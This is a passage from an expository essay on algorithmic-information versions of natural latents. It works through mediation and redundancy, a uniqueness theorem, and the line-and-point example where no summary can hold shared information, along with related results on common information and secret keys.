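- Redundancy: for each i, there is a φ′ᵢ such that the total length of Λ and φ′ᵢ is within ε′ bits of the shortest such input for xᵢ alone.

Either test is easy to pass on its own. For mediation, an agent can put the shortest description of the entire data set into Λ and let φᵢ be the number i, which picks out one drink. For redundancy, the agent can leave Λ empty and put everything into the φ′ᵢ. Passing both is hard because Λ must include whatever is relevant to more than one drink to pass mediation, and leave out whatever is missing from any of them to pass redundancy.

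If Λ contains no padding, one can rewrite the tests with K, to logarithmic precision:

Mediation: K(Λ) + Σ K(xᵢ|Λ) ≤ K(x₁,…,xₙ) + ε

Redundancy: K(Λ) + K(xᵢ|Λ) ≤ K(xᵢ) + ε′

By the chain rule, the redundancy inequality is the same as K(Λ|xᵢ) ≤ ε′. This is the probabilistic condition H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε with K in place of H, and it makes the version for strings deterministic. In the probabilistic theory, Wentworth and Lorell also worked with looser "stochastic" latents, which the pieces need not determine. They later said that these gave much less satisfying guarantees, and proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

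Mediation is a little stricter than its probabilistic counterpart. The chain rule splits the number of excess bits in the mediation inequality into two parts:

[Σ K(xᵢ|Λ) − K(x₁,…,xₙ|Λ)] + K(Λ|x₁,…,xₙ)

The bracket measures the information that the drinks still share once Λ is known. The last term measures the information in Λ that is unrelated to the drinks. A probabilistic mediator can carry any amount of irrelevant information without penalty, but here every irrelevant bit uses up slack.

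### Three strings with a common block

A string counts as random if its complexity is at least roughly its length, as in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026). To illustrate the two tests, take a random block r of 1,000 bits and three random blocks a, b and c of 10,000 bits each, all independent of one another. Let x₁ be r followed by a, x₂ be r followed by b, and x₃ be r followed by c. Each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ has a complexity of about 11,000 bits. Their joint complexity is about 31,000 bits, because a program for all three needs r only once.

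The table gives the total lengths that the definitions imply for six candidates. The redundancy column shows the value for the worst of the three strings.

| Candidate for Λ | Mediation total (shortest: 31,000) | Redundancy total (shortest: 11,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| First half of r | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| r | 31,000 | 11,000 |
| r and a | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| r and 500 unrelated random bits | 31,500 | 11,500 |
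| All three strings | 31,000 | 31,000 |

Only r passes both tests. If Λ is the first half of r, the other 500 bits have to go into each of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. They then appear three times instead of once, so mediation fails by 1,000 bits. If Λ is r and a together, it is 11,000 bits long, and describing x₂ takes another 10,000 bits for b. The total is 21,000 bits, so redundancy fails by 10,000 bits.

### What the two conditions guarantee

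The central theorem of the post concerns two strings that might belong to different agents. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same x₁, …, xₙ, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x stands for all the strings together. In other words, a short program computes Λ′ from Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which covers the probabilistic case, compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only connection between two pieces. Anything found at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

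Suppose Λ is a natural latent, so it satisfies both conditions, and let M be any other string that satisfies mediation. The theorem, with M as the mediator and Λ as the redundant string, implies that a short program computes Λ from M. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator. In the table, for example, deleting a from "r and a" leaves r.

Let R be any string that satisfies redundancy. With Λ as the mediator, a short program computes R from Λ, so Λ is the largest redundant string. For example, the first half of r is redundant, and a short program can extract it from r.

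If the customer and the bartender have each found a natural latent, both arguments apply to both strings, so a short program translates each into the other. For example, the bartender might store r backwards or with every bit flipped, and a few lines of code would convert it. A short program may take a very long time to run, though, because K measures only a program's length.

### The proof, in graphs of strings

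The proof turns each condition into a graph whose nodes are strings. Wentworth and Lorell count a graph as holding to within ε bits if

Σ K(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) − K(X₁,…,Xₘ) ≤ ε

This is the recursive form of the algorithmic Markov condition that Janzing and Schölkopf published in 2008, except that it allows a small error. The same string may appear at two nodes. For example, the graph Y ← X → Y holds if K(X) + 2K(Y|X) − K(X,Y) is small. By the chain rule, this quantity equals K(Y|X), so the graph means that X nearly determines Y.

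Mediation becomes a graph with an arrow from Λ to each xᵢ:

1. One permitted choice is to put the shortest program for all the strings into Λ and let φᵢ be the number i. The shortest possible total is therefore at most K(x), plus an overhead of order n log n for the numbering, which is negligible if the individual strings are long.
2. Any Λ that passes the test then has a total length of at most K(x) + ε plus this overhead.
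3. Λ takes up at least K(Λ) bits. Each φᵢ takes up at least about K(xᵢ|Λ), since it produces xᵢ with the help of Λ.
4. So K(Λ) + Σ K(xᵢ|Λ) is at most K(x) + ε, which is at most K(Λ,x) + ε. This is the inequality for the graph.

Redundancy becomes the graph Λ′ ← xᵢ → Λ′. Together, Λ′ and φ′ᵢ form a program p for xᵢ that is at most ε′ bits longer than the shortest. Because p produces xᵢ, the pair (p, xᵢ) is no more complex than p, so K(p,xᵢ) ≤ K(xᵢ) + ε′. The chain rule also gives K(p,xᵢ) = K(xᵢ) + K(p|xᵢ), so K(p|xᵢ) ≤ ε′. The same bound holds for Λ′, which is part of p. A string nearly determines its shortest programs because there are only a few of them. Someone who has the string can run all the programs of the right length and needs only a few extra bits to identify the one that is meant.

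Three rules for changing graphs do the rest, each at a logarithmic cost.

- The dangly bit lemma: if X nearly determines Y, one can add a copy of Y to any graph as a child of X. This adds K(Y|X) to the sum, and the joint complexity cannot go down, so the slack grows by at most K(Y|X).
- Re-rooting: in a chain of strings, any string can serve as the starting point. This is the chain rule applied in both orders to neighbouring strings.
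- Marginalisation: one can delete a string from the middle of a chain. In W → X → Y → Z, the strings before Y offer no further help with Z once Y is known, and this remains true when X is gone.

Take the mediation graph for two of the strings, x₁ ← Λ → x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ each nearly determine Λ′, one can attach a copy of Λ′ to both:

Λ′ ← x₁ ← Λ → x₂ → Λ′

Deleting x₁ and x₂ leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, which means that Λ nearly determines Λ′.

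### Constants, small summaries and subsets

One commenter on the post asked what the O(…) hides, and whether there are constants that depend only on the choice of universal machine. An explicit answer follows directly from the chain rule.

1. Given Λ, it is possible to describe all the strings by describing Λ′ once and then each string with its help. So K(x|Λ) ≤ K(Λ′|Λ) + Σ K(xᵢ|Λ,Λ′).
2. A separate description of xᵢ has to include Λ′ again, apart from the ε′ bits of it that xᵢ may lack. So K(xᵢ|Λ) ≥ K(Λ′|Λ) + K(xᵢ|Λ,Λ′) − ε′.
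3. Adding up step 2 over all n strings and subtracting step 1, we find that the separate descriptions exceed the joint one by at least (n − 1)·K(Λ′|Λ) − n·ε′ bits. Mediation limits this excess to ε.

Therefore, to logarithmic precision,

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (ε + n·ε′) / (n − 1)

For two strings this is ε + 2ε′, which matches the bound in the probabilistic theory. The table shows that the formula can be exact. The first half of r has a mediation slack of 1,000 bits over three strings, so it can lack at most 1,000/2 = 500 bits of r, and it lacks exactly 500. More examples of a drink tighten the bound. With 101 strings, an agent that is 1,000 bits short of the best joint description can have missed at most about ten bits of the common part.

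The logarithmic term is negligible in an example with a 1,000-bit summary, but it matters when the summary is small. The standard example in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* is a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. In the probabilistic theory, the bias is an approximate natural latent. A thousand rolls determine each probability to within a few hundredths, which takes about five bits to write down, so the five independent probabilities need about 25 bits. The rolls have a complexity of about 5,200 bits, and the logarithm of that is about 12. The proof uses the chain rule several times, with an error of that order each time. The total error may well exceed 25 bits, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents agree about the bias at all.

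Another commenter doubted a footnote in the post that says a natural latent over a set of strings is also a natural latent over any two or more of them. The commenter's concern was that a smaller set might share more information than the full set, and mediation would then seem to fail. A reply in the comments answered that a natural latent exists only if all information shared by any of the strings is present in every string. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ also had 200 bits in common that x₃ lacked. Then r would fail mediation by 200 bits, and adding those bits to r would make it fail redundancy on x₃ by the same amount.

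The footnote is correct, but the proof needs redundancy. Redundancy lets us recover Λ from a subset of the strings using ε′ bits, and we can then describe each remaining string xᵢ in K(xᵢ|Λ) bits. The full set therefore takes at most ε′ more bits to describe than the subset plus these separate descriptions. Substituting this bound into the mediation inequality gives mediation over the subset with slack ε + ε′. The commenter was right that mediation over all the strings does not by itself imply mediation over a subset. "r and a" mediates over all three strings, but describing x₂ and x₃ with it takes 11,000 + 20,000 = 31,000 bits, when 21,000 are enough.

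### Back to the bar

Wentworth and Lorell first consider a bar that serves only shots of vodka. The customer and the bartender have seen the same shots, and each has found a natural latent over them, so a short program translates one summary into the other. The bartender makes a new shot by running the summary on a fresh random string. If the shots are like the strings in the table, the result is r followed by 10,000 new random bits. The customer, who has r or something equivalent, can describe the new shot in 10,000 bits, like every earlier one, and so can recognise it as vodka.

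Real bars serve several kinds of drink, so the agents must also agree on which drinks belong together. In the post's example of eight drinks, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 have another, and drinks 6 and 8 have a third. Drinks from different groups share no information. Both agents look for a division like this, in which each group has a nonempty natural latent and the groups are independent.

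If such a division exists, it is unique. Any two drinks in the same group share information, because both contain the group's latent, while drinks in different groups share none. If we draw a line between every two drinks that share information, the groups are the connected clusters, so anyone who draws the lines correctly will find the same groups. The theorem then ensures that the two agents' summaries of each group match. When the customer points to drink 7, the bartender looks up its group and makes another drink from that group's summary.

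This only works if drinks of different kinds share nothing, and in practice any two drinks share a great deal, since both are liquids in containers and obey the same physics. Suppose that all eight drinks have 8,000 bits in common and that each group has a further 1,000 bits of its own. Every drink then has a line to every other, so they form a single cluster. The 8,000 bits are not a natural latent over that cluster, because they leave out the group blocks. The descriptions would repeat the group's block three extra times in the group of four and one extra time in each pair, for a total excess of 5,000 bits.

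Wentworth and Lorell solve this by conditioning everything on background information, as Janzing and Schölkopf did with the code for human DNA. If both agents already know what liquids and glasses are like, the 8,000 bits drop out and the three groups reappear. This conditioning is also their main explanation for why the complicated real world should contain such simple structures. They guess that natural latents also organise most of the background knowledge, which would let the agents coordinate on what to take as known. This is plausible, but the post contains no argument for it. The guess matters because an agent that treats less as known will draw more lines and may find no groups at all.

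Colour and strength can prevent the agents from categorising drinks even with shared background information. Suppose there are four drinks: strong blue, weak blue, strong pink and weak pink. Each colour and each strength corresponds to a block of 1,000 bits. The strong blue drink shares its colour block with the weak blue one and its strength block with the strong pink one, and the weak pink drink also shares one block with each of those two. All four form a single cluster, but no block is present in all of them, so the cluster has no natural latent. Both agents will find that no division of the required kind exists, so they won't settle on different categories as they did when one went by alcohol content and the other by colour. This avoids a misunderstanding, but the customer still has no way to order.

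Wentworth and Lorell say they haven't worked out how approximation affects the grouping. In a real bar, two drinks might share 30 bits, and one agent might count this as a connection while the other ignores it. They expect such disagreements to do little damage to the summaries if each group is large, because the uniqueness proof needs only two drinks from a group.

### What the agents must already have in common

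In the probabilistic theory, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents make the same predictions about what they will observe. The theory for strings instead assumes that both agents measure program length on the same machine and rely only on background knowledge that they expect the other to have. A footnote in *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* allows for different machines by adding the length of a program that simulates one on the other to the slack.

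The agents must also divide the world into the same pieces. The post assumes that both of them see the same drinks and already treat each as a separate object, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov*, a follow-up from December 2025, makes this the main objection. A theory of concepts should explain why people think in terms of strawberries and chairs rather than, say, half a strawberry together with half a table, but a method that starts from a list of separate strings takes that division as given.

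The follow-up proposes to start from several agents' models of the world instead. It treats each model as a program that turns observations into predictions or actions, and looks for the shortest way to build all the programs from common parts. If two agents work out their beliefs about strawberries in the same way but act on them differently, the shortest construction contains the strawberry part once and uses it twice. This approach doesn't require dividing the world into parts beforehand. But the shared parts now come from a particular collection of minds, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis was supposed to use facts about the world to explain why minds agree.

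### Does a random generator give a natural latent?

In a detailed comment on the post, a reviewer welcomes the result as evidence that natural latents are more than a by-product of thinking in Bayesian networks. The reviewer is probably Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher. The comment mentions the reviewer's recent invention of efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity, and a Manifund funding proposal, *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, builds on recent work by Kosoy to look for a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity. The reviewer had not seen an algorithmic version of Bayesian networks before, although Janzing and Schölkopf had published one well over a decade earlier.

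The main complaint in the review is that the post has no rigorous examples and no proof that natural latents for strings exist. The reviewer suggests constructing examples by choosing a complicated program Λ that always halts and running it on long random strings φ₁, …, φₙ to get outputs x₁, …, xₙ. The reviewer thinks, but isn't certain, that Λ would then be a natural latent over the outputs with high probability.

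The construction fails for some programs. Let Λ contain a random key of 1,000 bits, and let it flip the bits of its input wherever the key has a 1 (an XOR). If each φᵢ is a random string of 1,000 bits, the outputs have nothing in common that anyone could find, as in the previous section's example of a common cause that nobody can recover from its effects. Three outputs then have a joint complexity of about 3,000 bits. The key adds 1,000 bits to any description that includes it, so mediation takes 4,000 bits when 3,000 would do, and redundancy takes 2,000 when 1,000 would do. Λ therefore fails both tests by 1,000 bits. The natural latent over these outputs is the empty string.

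An observer may be able to discover a generator from many outputs even though it isn't a natural latent, because Λ must be recoverable from each output alone. Suppose the program instead prints φᵢ unaltered, followed by one bit indicating whether φᵢ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where the key has a 1. Each output gives one equation about the key, and 2,000 outputs almost certainly determine all of it. The joint description is then 1,000 bits shorter than the separate ones, so the key satisfies mediation. But a single output reveals just one bit of the key, so redundancy fails by 999 bits. No other string can take the key's place. Any two outputs are still independent, so a string recoverable from each of them must be nearly empty, and an empty summary fails mediation by 1,000 bits.

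The fix is to require that a short program can recover Λ from each output separately, meaning K(Λ|xᵢ) ≤ ε′. One can derive in two steps that this is enough when the φᵢ are random and independent of Λ and of one another.

1. The requirement is the redundancy condition itself, by the chain rule.
2. Λ is a common cause with independent inputs, so the outputs share nothing once Λ is known, as in the previous section. Σ K(xᵢ|Λ) therefore equals K(x|Λ), and K(Λ) + K(x|Λ) equals K(x) + K(Λ|x). The last term is at most ε′, so mediation holds with slack ε′.

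A program that prints r followed by its input meets the requirement and produces the strings in the table. Natural latents for strings therefore exist, although the repaired construction assumes redundancy rather than deriving it. This leaves open how often real-world generators can be recovered from a single product.

The vodka story has the same gap. Wentworth and Lorell infer that the bartender's summary is natural over the old shots and the new one because the new shot comes from the same generator. But suppose the bartender's program reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the program prints r followed by the rest of the input, and if it is 1, the program prints the rest without r. The program can still produce all the old shots, using one extra input bit for each. With three shots, it satisfies mediation with a slack of three bits and redundancy with a slack of one, up to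 the few bits of extra code. It also contains the same information as the customer's r. Yet half of the drinks it produces from fresh random strings will be unrelated to vodka.

More examples solve this problem. After 1,000 shots, the useless first bits would add 1,000 bits to the joint description, so the program would fail mediation. With only a few examples, the theorem guarantees that the agents' summaries contain the same information, but the agents may still disagree about what the next drink will be like.

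The reviewer also doubts that compression alone can explain the categories people use. Some features matter more to an agent's decisions than others, depending on what the agent wants and on the laws of its universe, and the more important ones probably influence which categories are worth having. The reviewer thinks a theory this abstract cannot capture that influence, except perhaps partly with rate-distortion theory, which studies how much detail one can discard for a given tolerance of error.

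The theorem's logarithmic error makes this objection stronger. Stating whether a drink is poisoned may take a single bit, while stating the positions of its bubbles takes thousands. Every bit adds equally to program length, and one bit is far smaller than the error, so two agents could meet all the conditions and still disagree about which drinks are safe.

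## A point on a line: shared information that no summary can hold

The uniqueness theorem helps the customer and the bartender only if natural latents exist, and Wentworth and Lorell concede in *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* that nothing guarantees this. The examples so far without a natural latent all had at least three strings, but two strings can lack one too. They can share 1,000 bits even though no string holds only those bits.

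### When two strings have a natural latent

For two strings, a single equation connects mediation, redundancy and mutual information. The mediation slack of a string Λ is the number of bits by which a description built on Λ exceeds the shortest description of both strings, K(Λ) + K(x|Λ) + K(y|Λ) − K(x,y). By the chain rule, K(x|Λ) = K(x) + K(Λ|x) − K(Λ), and the same holds for y. Substituting both gives, to logarithmic precision,

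mediation slack = I(x:y) − K(Λ) + K(Λ|x) + K(Λ|y)

If Λ is a natural latent, then the slack, K(Λ|x) and K(Λ|y) are all near zero, so K(Λ) must be close to I(x:y). Conversely, if short programs compute Λ from x alone and from y alone, and K(Λ) is close to I(x:y), then the slack is near zero and Λ is a natural latent. The result is the same if mediation is instead expressed as I(x:y|Λ) being near zero, because I(x:y|Λ) differs from the slack only by K(Λ|x,y), which is at most K(Λ|x).

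The *extractable common information* of two strings is the length of the longest string that short programs can compute from each of them separately. Two strings therefore have a natural latent exactly when their extractable common information equals their mutual information.

The slack cannot be negative, so K(Λ) is at most I(x:y) + K(Λ|x) + K(Λ|y). *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings* (Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues, 2002) proved this limit for strings that are simple given x and simple given y. It also proved that if such a string reaches the limit, a short program can compute any other such string from it. This is the two-string case of the result that a natural latent is the largest redundant string.

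### Two pairs with the same complexities

Let x be the first 2,000 bits of a random 3,000-bit string, and y the last 2,000. As in the earlier coin-toss example, x and y share about 1,000 bits. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* uses overlapping pieces like these as the easy case, because the shared information is visible as the block in the middle. That block is a natural latent, as r was for the three strings in the previous section.

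The other pair comes from geometry. A finite field is a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by the usual rules. One such field has 2^1,000 elements, so each element fits in a string of 1,000 bits. A random slope a and a random intercept b from this field define a line ℓ. A third random element c, with d = a·c + b, gives a point p = (c, d) on the line.

The line and the point each take 2,000 bits to describe. The pair takes only 3,000, because a, b and c determine d. These three complexities are the same as for the overlapping strings, so I(ℓ:p) is again about 1,000. There are 2^2,000 lines, but only about 2^1,000 pass through any one point, so someone who knows the point needs 1,000 fewer bits to identify the line.

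These 1,000 bits are harder to identify. They aren't the slope, because lines of every slope pass through the point. They aren't the intercept either, because nearly every point has a line through it for each possible intercept. The table gives the values for some candidates, derived from the definitions and the equation above.

| Pair | Candidate z | K(z) | Bits missing from the first string | Bits missing from the second string | Mediation slack |
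|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping strings | The overlap | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line and point | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Line and point | The slope | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Line and point | The whole line | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Line and point | Both together | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

For the line and the point, every candidate in the table fails somewhere by 1,000 bits. A candidate outside the table might do better, so we need a proof that covers every string.

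### Why every mediator fails

Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov (2024), in *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography*, prove a theorem about curves and the points on them. For lines, it implies that if a string w makes the line and the point independent, so that I(ℓ:p|w) is zero to logarithmic precision, then w must contain at least roughly n bits of information about one of them that the other does not supply, where n is the number of bits in a field element (1,000 in the example).

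Let α = I(w:ℓ|p) be the information that w adds about the line given the point, and let β = I(w:p|ℓ) be the information that w adds about the point given the line. By the theorem, α or β is at least about n. The proof turns w into a set of lines and a set of points, then counts the pairs in which the point lies on the line.

1. Given the point, the line has n bits left, and w supplies α of them. Since the point adds nothing about the line once w is known, K(ℓ|w) = n − α. In the same way K(p|w) = n − β, and K(ℓ,p|w) is the sum, 2n − α − β.
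2. Let L be the set of all lines that are no more complex than ℓ given w, and let P be the set of all points that are no more complex than p given w. There are only so many short programs, so L has at most about 2^(n−α) lines and P at most about 2^(n−β) points.
3. Someone who has w can run all the short programs and list every case of a point in P lying on a line in L. The pair (ℓ, p) is somewhere on that list, so its position is enough to identify it. As this takes 2n − α − β bits, the list must have at least about 2^(2n−α−β) entries.
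4. That is about the size of L times the size of P. An average line in L therefore passes through nearly all the points in P, apart from a factor that is polynomial in n (a logarithmic error in program length becomes a polynomial factor in a count).
5. Two different lines meet in at most one point. Pick the k lines in L with the most points from P. Together they cover at least about k·2^(n−β) − k²/2 different points. If k is larger than the polynomial factors but much smaller than 2^(n−β), this is more points than P has.

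The contradiction disappears only if P is too small for a suitable k to exist, which requires β to be about n, or if L has fewer than k lines, which requires α to be about n. This proves the theorem.

For example, if w supplied only 500 bits on each side, L and P would each have about 2^500 members and would need about 2^1,000 meetings between them. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* shows by a counting argument that M lines and M points can have at most about M^1.5 meetings, which is 2^750 here.

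Any string that mediates between the line and the point therefore fails redundancy by about 1,000 bits. The whole line and the whole point are both mediators, and no other mediator can come closer to redundancy than they do.

### The cost of an approximate summary

A natural latent may fail its conditions by some slack, so it matters how close a string can come. Chernov and colleagues have an inequality that applies to every string z, whether or not it mediates:

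K(z) ≤ 2K(z|ℓ) + 2K(z|p) + O(log n)

The proof is for two perpendicular lines through the origin of three-dimensional space over a finite field, which meet the same counting condition as a line and a point. If producing a string z takes ten extra bits given the line and ten given the point, then z has at most 40 bits plus the logarithmic term. Any string that is easy to obtain from both is therefore nearly empty, so the extractable common information is close to zero even though the mutual information is 1,000 bits.

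The inequality follows from the same kind of count. Write m for K(z), s for K(z|ℓ) and t for K(z|p).

1. The lines that are as simple as ℓ given z number about 2^(2n+s−m), and the points that are as simple as p given z number about 2^(2n+t−m). There must be at least about 2^(3n−m) meetings between them.
2. A lemma of Chernov and colleagues limits the meetings between A lines and B points to 2B if A is at most √B, and to 2A√B otherwise.
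3. In the 2B case, 3n − m is at most 2n + t − m, so t is at least n. Since m is at most n + s + t by the limit on common strings, it is at most s + 2t.
4. In the 2A√B case, 3n − m is at most (2n + s − m) + (2n + t − m)/2, which simplifies to m ≤ 2s + t.

In both cases m is at most 2s + 2t.

Putting this into the equation for the mediation slack gives a result that bears directly on natural latents. For every string z,

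mediation slack + K(z|ℓ) + K(z|p) ≥ n − O(log n)

The left side, ε + 2ε′, limits the disagreement between two agents in the uniqueness theorem. For the line and the point, it is never smaller than the mutual information, and the empty string achieves that value. So no summary of this pair gives a better guarantee of agreement than the empty string does.

A partial summary can still shorten descriptions. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015) restates a sharper trade-off from Chernov and colleagues. If a 1,000-bit z leaves equally much of the line and the point to describe, it leaves at least about 1,333 bits of each, whereas the overlap of the two overlapping strings leaves 1,000. Reducing both remainders to 1,000 bits requires a z of at least 1,500 bits.

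The field in the example contains a smaller field with 2^500 elements, so there is a string z that does this. Romashchenko (2025) describes it in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*. The string has 1,500 bits, of which the line and the point each lack 500, and given z, the information they share falls from 1,000 bits to 500. He also proves that no such string exists if the number of elements in the field is prime. For such a field, when the line and the point each lack 500 bits of a string, they still share at least about 571 bits given that string. So even two line-and-point pairs with the same three complexities can differ in how well a partial summary works.

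### From Gács and Körner to expander graphs

Péter Gács and János Körner discovered the gap between mutual and common information in 1973, in Shannon's setting. They drew two random variables X and Y together many times and asked how much of the same randomness one can extract from either variable's record alone. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives the answer in terms of the table of joint probabilities. The extractable amount is zero unless the possible outcomes split into separate blocks, so that X and Y each reveal the block. It equals the mutual information only if X and Y are also independent within each block.

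Ordinary noise violates this demanding condition. Let X be a fair coin toss and let Y be a copy of it that is wrong 11% of the time. All four combinations of X and Y can occur, so there is only one block and nothing can be extracted, but the mutual information is about half a bit per toss.

Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, considered two long strings that are noisy copies of each other, differing in a fixed fraction of their positions. He asked how long a common message must be if each string's recipient also gets a separate one. For strings of 1,000 bits that differ in 11% of positions, the mutual information is about 500 bits. His bounds imply that if 500 bits of each string are sent separately, the shortest common message is between about 562 and 592 bits long. A natural latent would have 500 bits, so the excess is between 12% and 18%, compared with 50% for the line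 and the point. Noisy copies therefore have no natural latent in the strict sense, but they come much closer to having one than the line and the point do.

In *On common information*, Muchnik (1998) found an easier proof for individual strings and showed that there are many pairs whose common information one cannot write down. Chernov and colleagues added the geometric examples and a pair with no largest common string. Suppose x contains 1,000 pairs of random blocks, each block 1,000 bits long, and y contains one block from each pair, chosen at random. Each block in y is easy to find in x, since its position among the 2,000 blocks takes only about 11 bits to state. But finding them all takes 1,000 bits, one per pair to specify which block to take. Chernov and colleagues prove that no string contains all the common blocks and is also easy to compute from x alone and from y alone.

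In this case the failure is mild. If we use y as the summary, it mediates perfectly, and x lacks only 1,000 of y's million bits. So y counts as a natural latent if we allow a slack of 0.1%, but nothing does if we require logarithmic precision.

Recent work explains what the bad cases have in common. The lines and points form a graph in which a line is connected to each point that lies on it. A string w that makes the line and the point independent picks out some lines and some points with unusually many connections between them, as in the proof above. An *expander* is a graph with no such dense patches, because the number of connections between any two large sets is close to what their sizes would predict. One can test for this with the graph's eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from its table of connections. The smaller the second-largest eigenvalue is compared with the largest, the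 more evenly the connections are spread.

Caillat-Grenier and colleagues use eigenvalues to prove a companion result. Suppose w contains nothing about the line beyond what the point supplies. Then w is either independent of the line altogether or contains at least n bits about the point that the line does not supply. Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to random variables. Matveev and Romashchenko (2026), in *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality*, conjectured a lower bound, in terms of the two eigenvalues, on the sum

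I(X:Y|W) + I(X:W|Y) + I(Y:W|X)

for every possible auxiliary variable W. They proved it in October, and Matveev and Romashchenko (2026), in *Beyond Mutual Information*, call the smallest value of this sum the *entanglement* of X and Y. It is zero when one can extract all the mutual information. For a random line and a random point on it, the bound works out to n, up to a logarithmic term, which is the greatest value possible.

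The paper also defines a pair's extension profile as the set of all combinations of H(X|W), H(Y|W) and I(X:Y|W) that different choices of W can produce. A function describing the profile's lower boundary reaches its upper limit exactly when all the mutual information is extractable. For expanders with equal sides and the smallest possible second eigenvalue, the function is within a logarithmic term of its lower limit. These pairs are therefore almost as hard to summarise as any pair with the same entropies.

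We can't tell whether a summary exists from H(X), H(Y) and the mutual information I(X:Y) alone. Another theorem in the paper shows that, apart from overall scale, a pair with nearly maximal entanglement can come as close as we like to any permissible combination of these three numbers. Overlapping blocks, which have an exact summary, can also realise any such combination.

### A secret key instead of a summary

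The 1,000 bits are more than the result of a subtraction, even though no string holds them. Romashchenko and Zimand (2019) show in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* that two people can use such shared information to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Suppose Alice has the line and Bob has the point. Alice announces the slope a. Bob knows that his point is on the line, so he computes the intercept b = d − a·c. Both now have b, and the eavesdropper, who has heard only a, knows nothing about b. This key is 1,000 bits long, exactly the mutual information.

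Romashchenko and Zimand prove that for any two strings x and y, not only a point and a line, the longest secret key that the two holders can agree on by public discussion has length I(x:y), to logarithmic precision. They assume that both people know the complexities of x, y and the pair, and may use random choices. Mutual information therefore measures how long a secret key two people can agree on by talking, even if there's nothing they could both write down without talking.

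The key cannot serve as a summary, though, because it depends on what Alice announces. If she had announced b instead, Bob would have computed the slope as (d − b)/c, provided c is not zero, and the slope would have become the key. The slope and the intercept are independent, so two teams with the same line and the same point can get unrelated keys. Natural latents are useful because they rule out this sort of disagreement.

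Agreeing on the key also takes a lot of communication. Caillat-Grenier and colleagues apply their theorem to the public messages and the key together, and show that for a key of full length, either Alice or Bob must send about 1,000 bits alone, so they cannot split the communication equally. Romashchenko shows that for a shorter key, the arithmetic of the field matters again. If Alice and Bob each send 500 bits, they can agree on a 500-bit key when the field has a subfield of the right size, but on at most about 429 bits when the field's number of elements is prime. If they send clearly fewer than 1,000 bits in total, the key shrinks to almost nothing.

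Three people can also share a secret this way. Romashchenko and Zimand give Alice, Bob and Charlie one point each on the same line. Each point takes 2,000 bits, and all three together take 5,000. They have to broadcast 4,500 bits in total for each to learn all the points, which leaves a 500-bit secret. Any two of the points are independent, so the secret comes from a relation that only appears with all three.

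### What this means for natural abstraction

The line and the point show that repeated information isn't enough for different agents to converge. One agent could use the line as its latent and another the point. Both latents mediate perfectly, yet neither agent could work out the other's latent without 1,000 further bits. The hypothesis holds only if the world repeats information in a form that an agent can recover from each place separately.

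Whether a summary can hold the shared information depends on the objects and, in some cases, on what the observer already knows. Caillat-Grenier and colleagues note that their theorems still hold if everyone also has a string that is independent of the line and the point. Background information about the line and the point, however, can change the result. An observer who already knows the slope can compute the intercept from either the line or the point, so the intercept is a natural latent for that observer. For an observer who already knows the intercept, the slope is a natural latent instead.

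Suppose that, for an observer with background knowledge v, a string z is a natural latent. Then v and z together make the line and the point independent, so by the theorem they contain roughly 1,000 bits about one of the two that the other doesn't supply. Given v, one can compute z from either the line or the point, so z contributes almost none of those bits and v must already contain them. The observer therefore needs roughly 1,000 bits about this particular line or this particular point, which general knowledge of geometry or physics doesn't provide.

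Whether physical systems are more like overlapping strings or more like a line and a point is an empirical question. A ball rolling at constant speed gives some idea of what the answer depends on. If the ball has speed a and starts at place b, a sighting at time c and place d satisfies d = a·c + b. Suppose that two regions each contain a record of some sightings at different times, with arithmetic still done in the finite field. The values below come from counting the free numbers in each case.

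- With one sighting in each region, the records share nothing, because some path fits any two sightings.
- With one sighting in one region and two in the other, they share 1,000 bits. The two sightings determine the path, so this is the line and the point again, with some extra random bits for the times. Caillat-Grenier and colleagues prove that their inequality survives such additions, so there is no summary.
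- With two sightings in each region, they share 2,000 bits. Either record determines the path, and the path is a natural latent.

The result depends on whether each region alone contains enough information to determine the path. The example is only suggestive for real balls, because the proof requires two different paths to cross at most once, whereas two nearly identical real paths agree at many times to within measurement error.

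Noise can have the same effect. Taken strictly, the Gács–Körner theorem rules out a common part even for the two batches of 1,000 coin flips with the same unknown bias, since every pair of outcomes can occur. Yet seeing one whole batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. A common part in the theorem's sense must leave no uncertainty, while a natural latent with some slack can leave a little. The uncertainty is small here because each batch contains a thousand separate traces of the bias, whereas a single noisy copy contains only one trace of each bit.

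This gives some reason to expect summaries for large objects, such as the gear whose speed of rotation can be worked out from any tooth, but only summaries of quantities that each object records many times. Two regions of the world may instead share a great deal of information through relations like the one between a path and a single sighting. Measuring how much information they share would not show whether a summary can hold it. To find out, one has to look for a candidate summary and try to recover it from each region alone.

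## One string on its own: separating structure from noise

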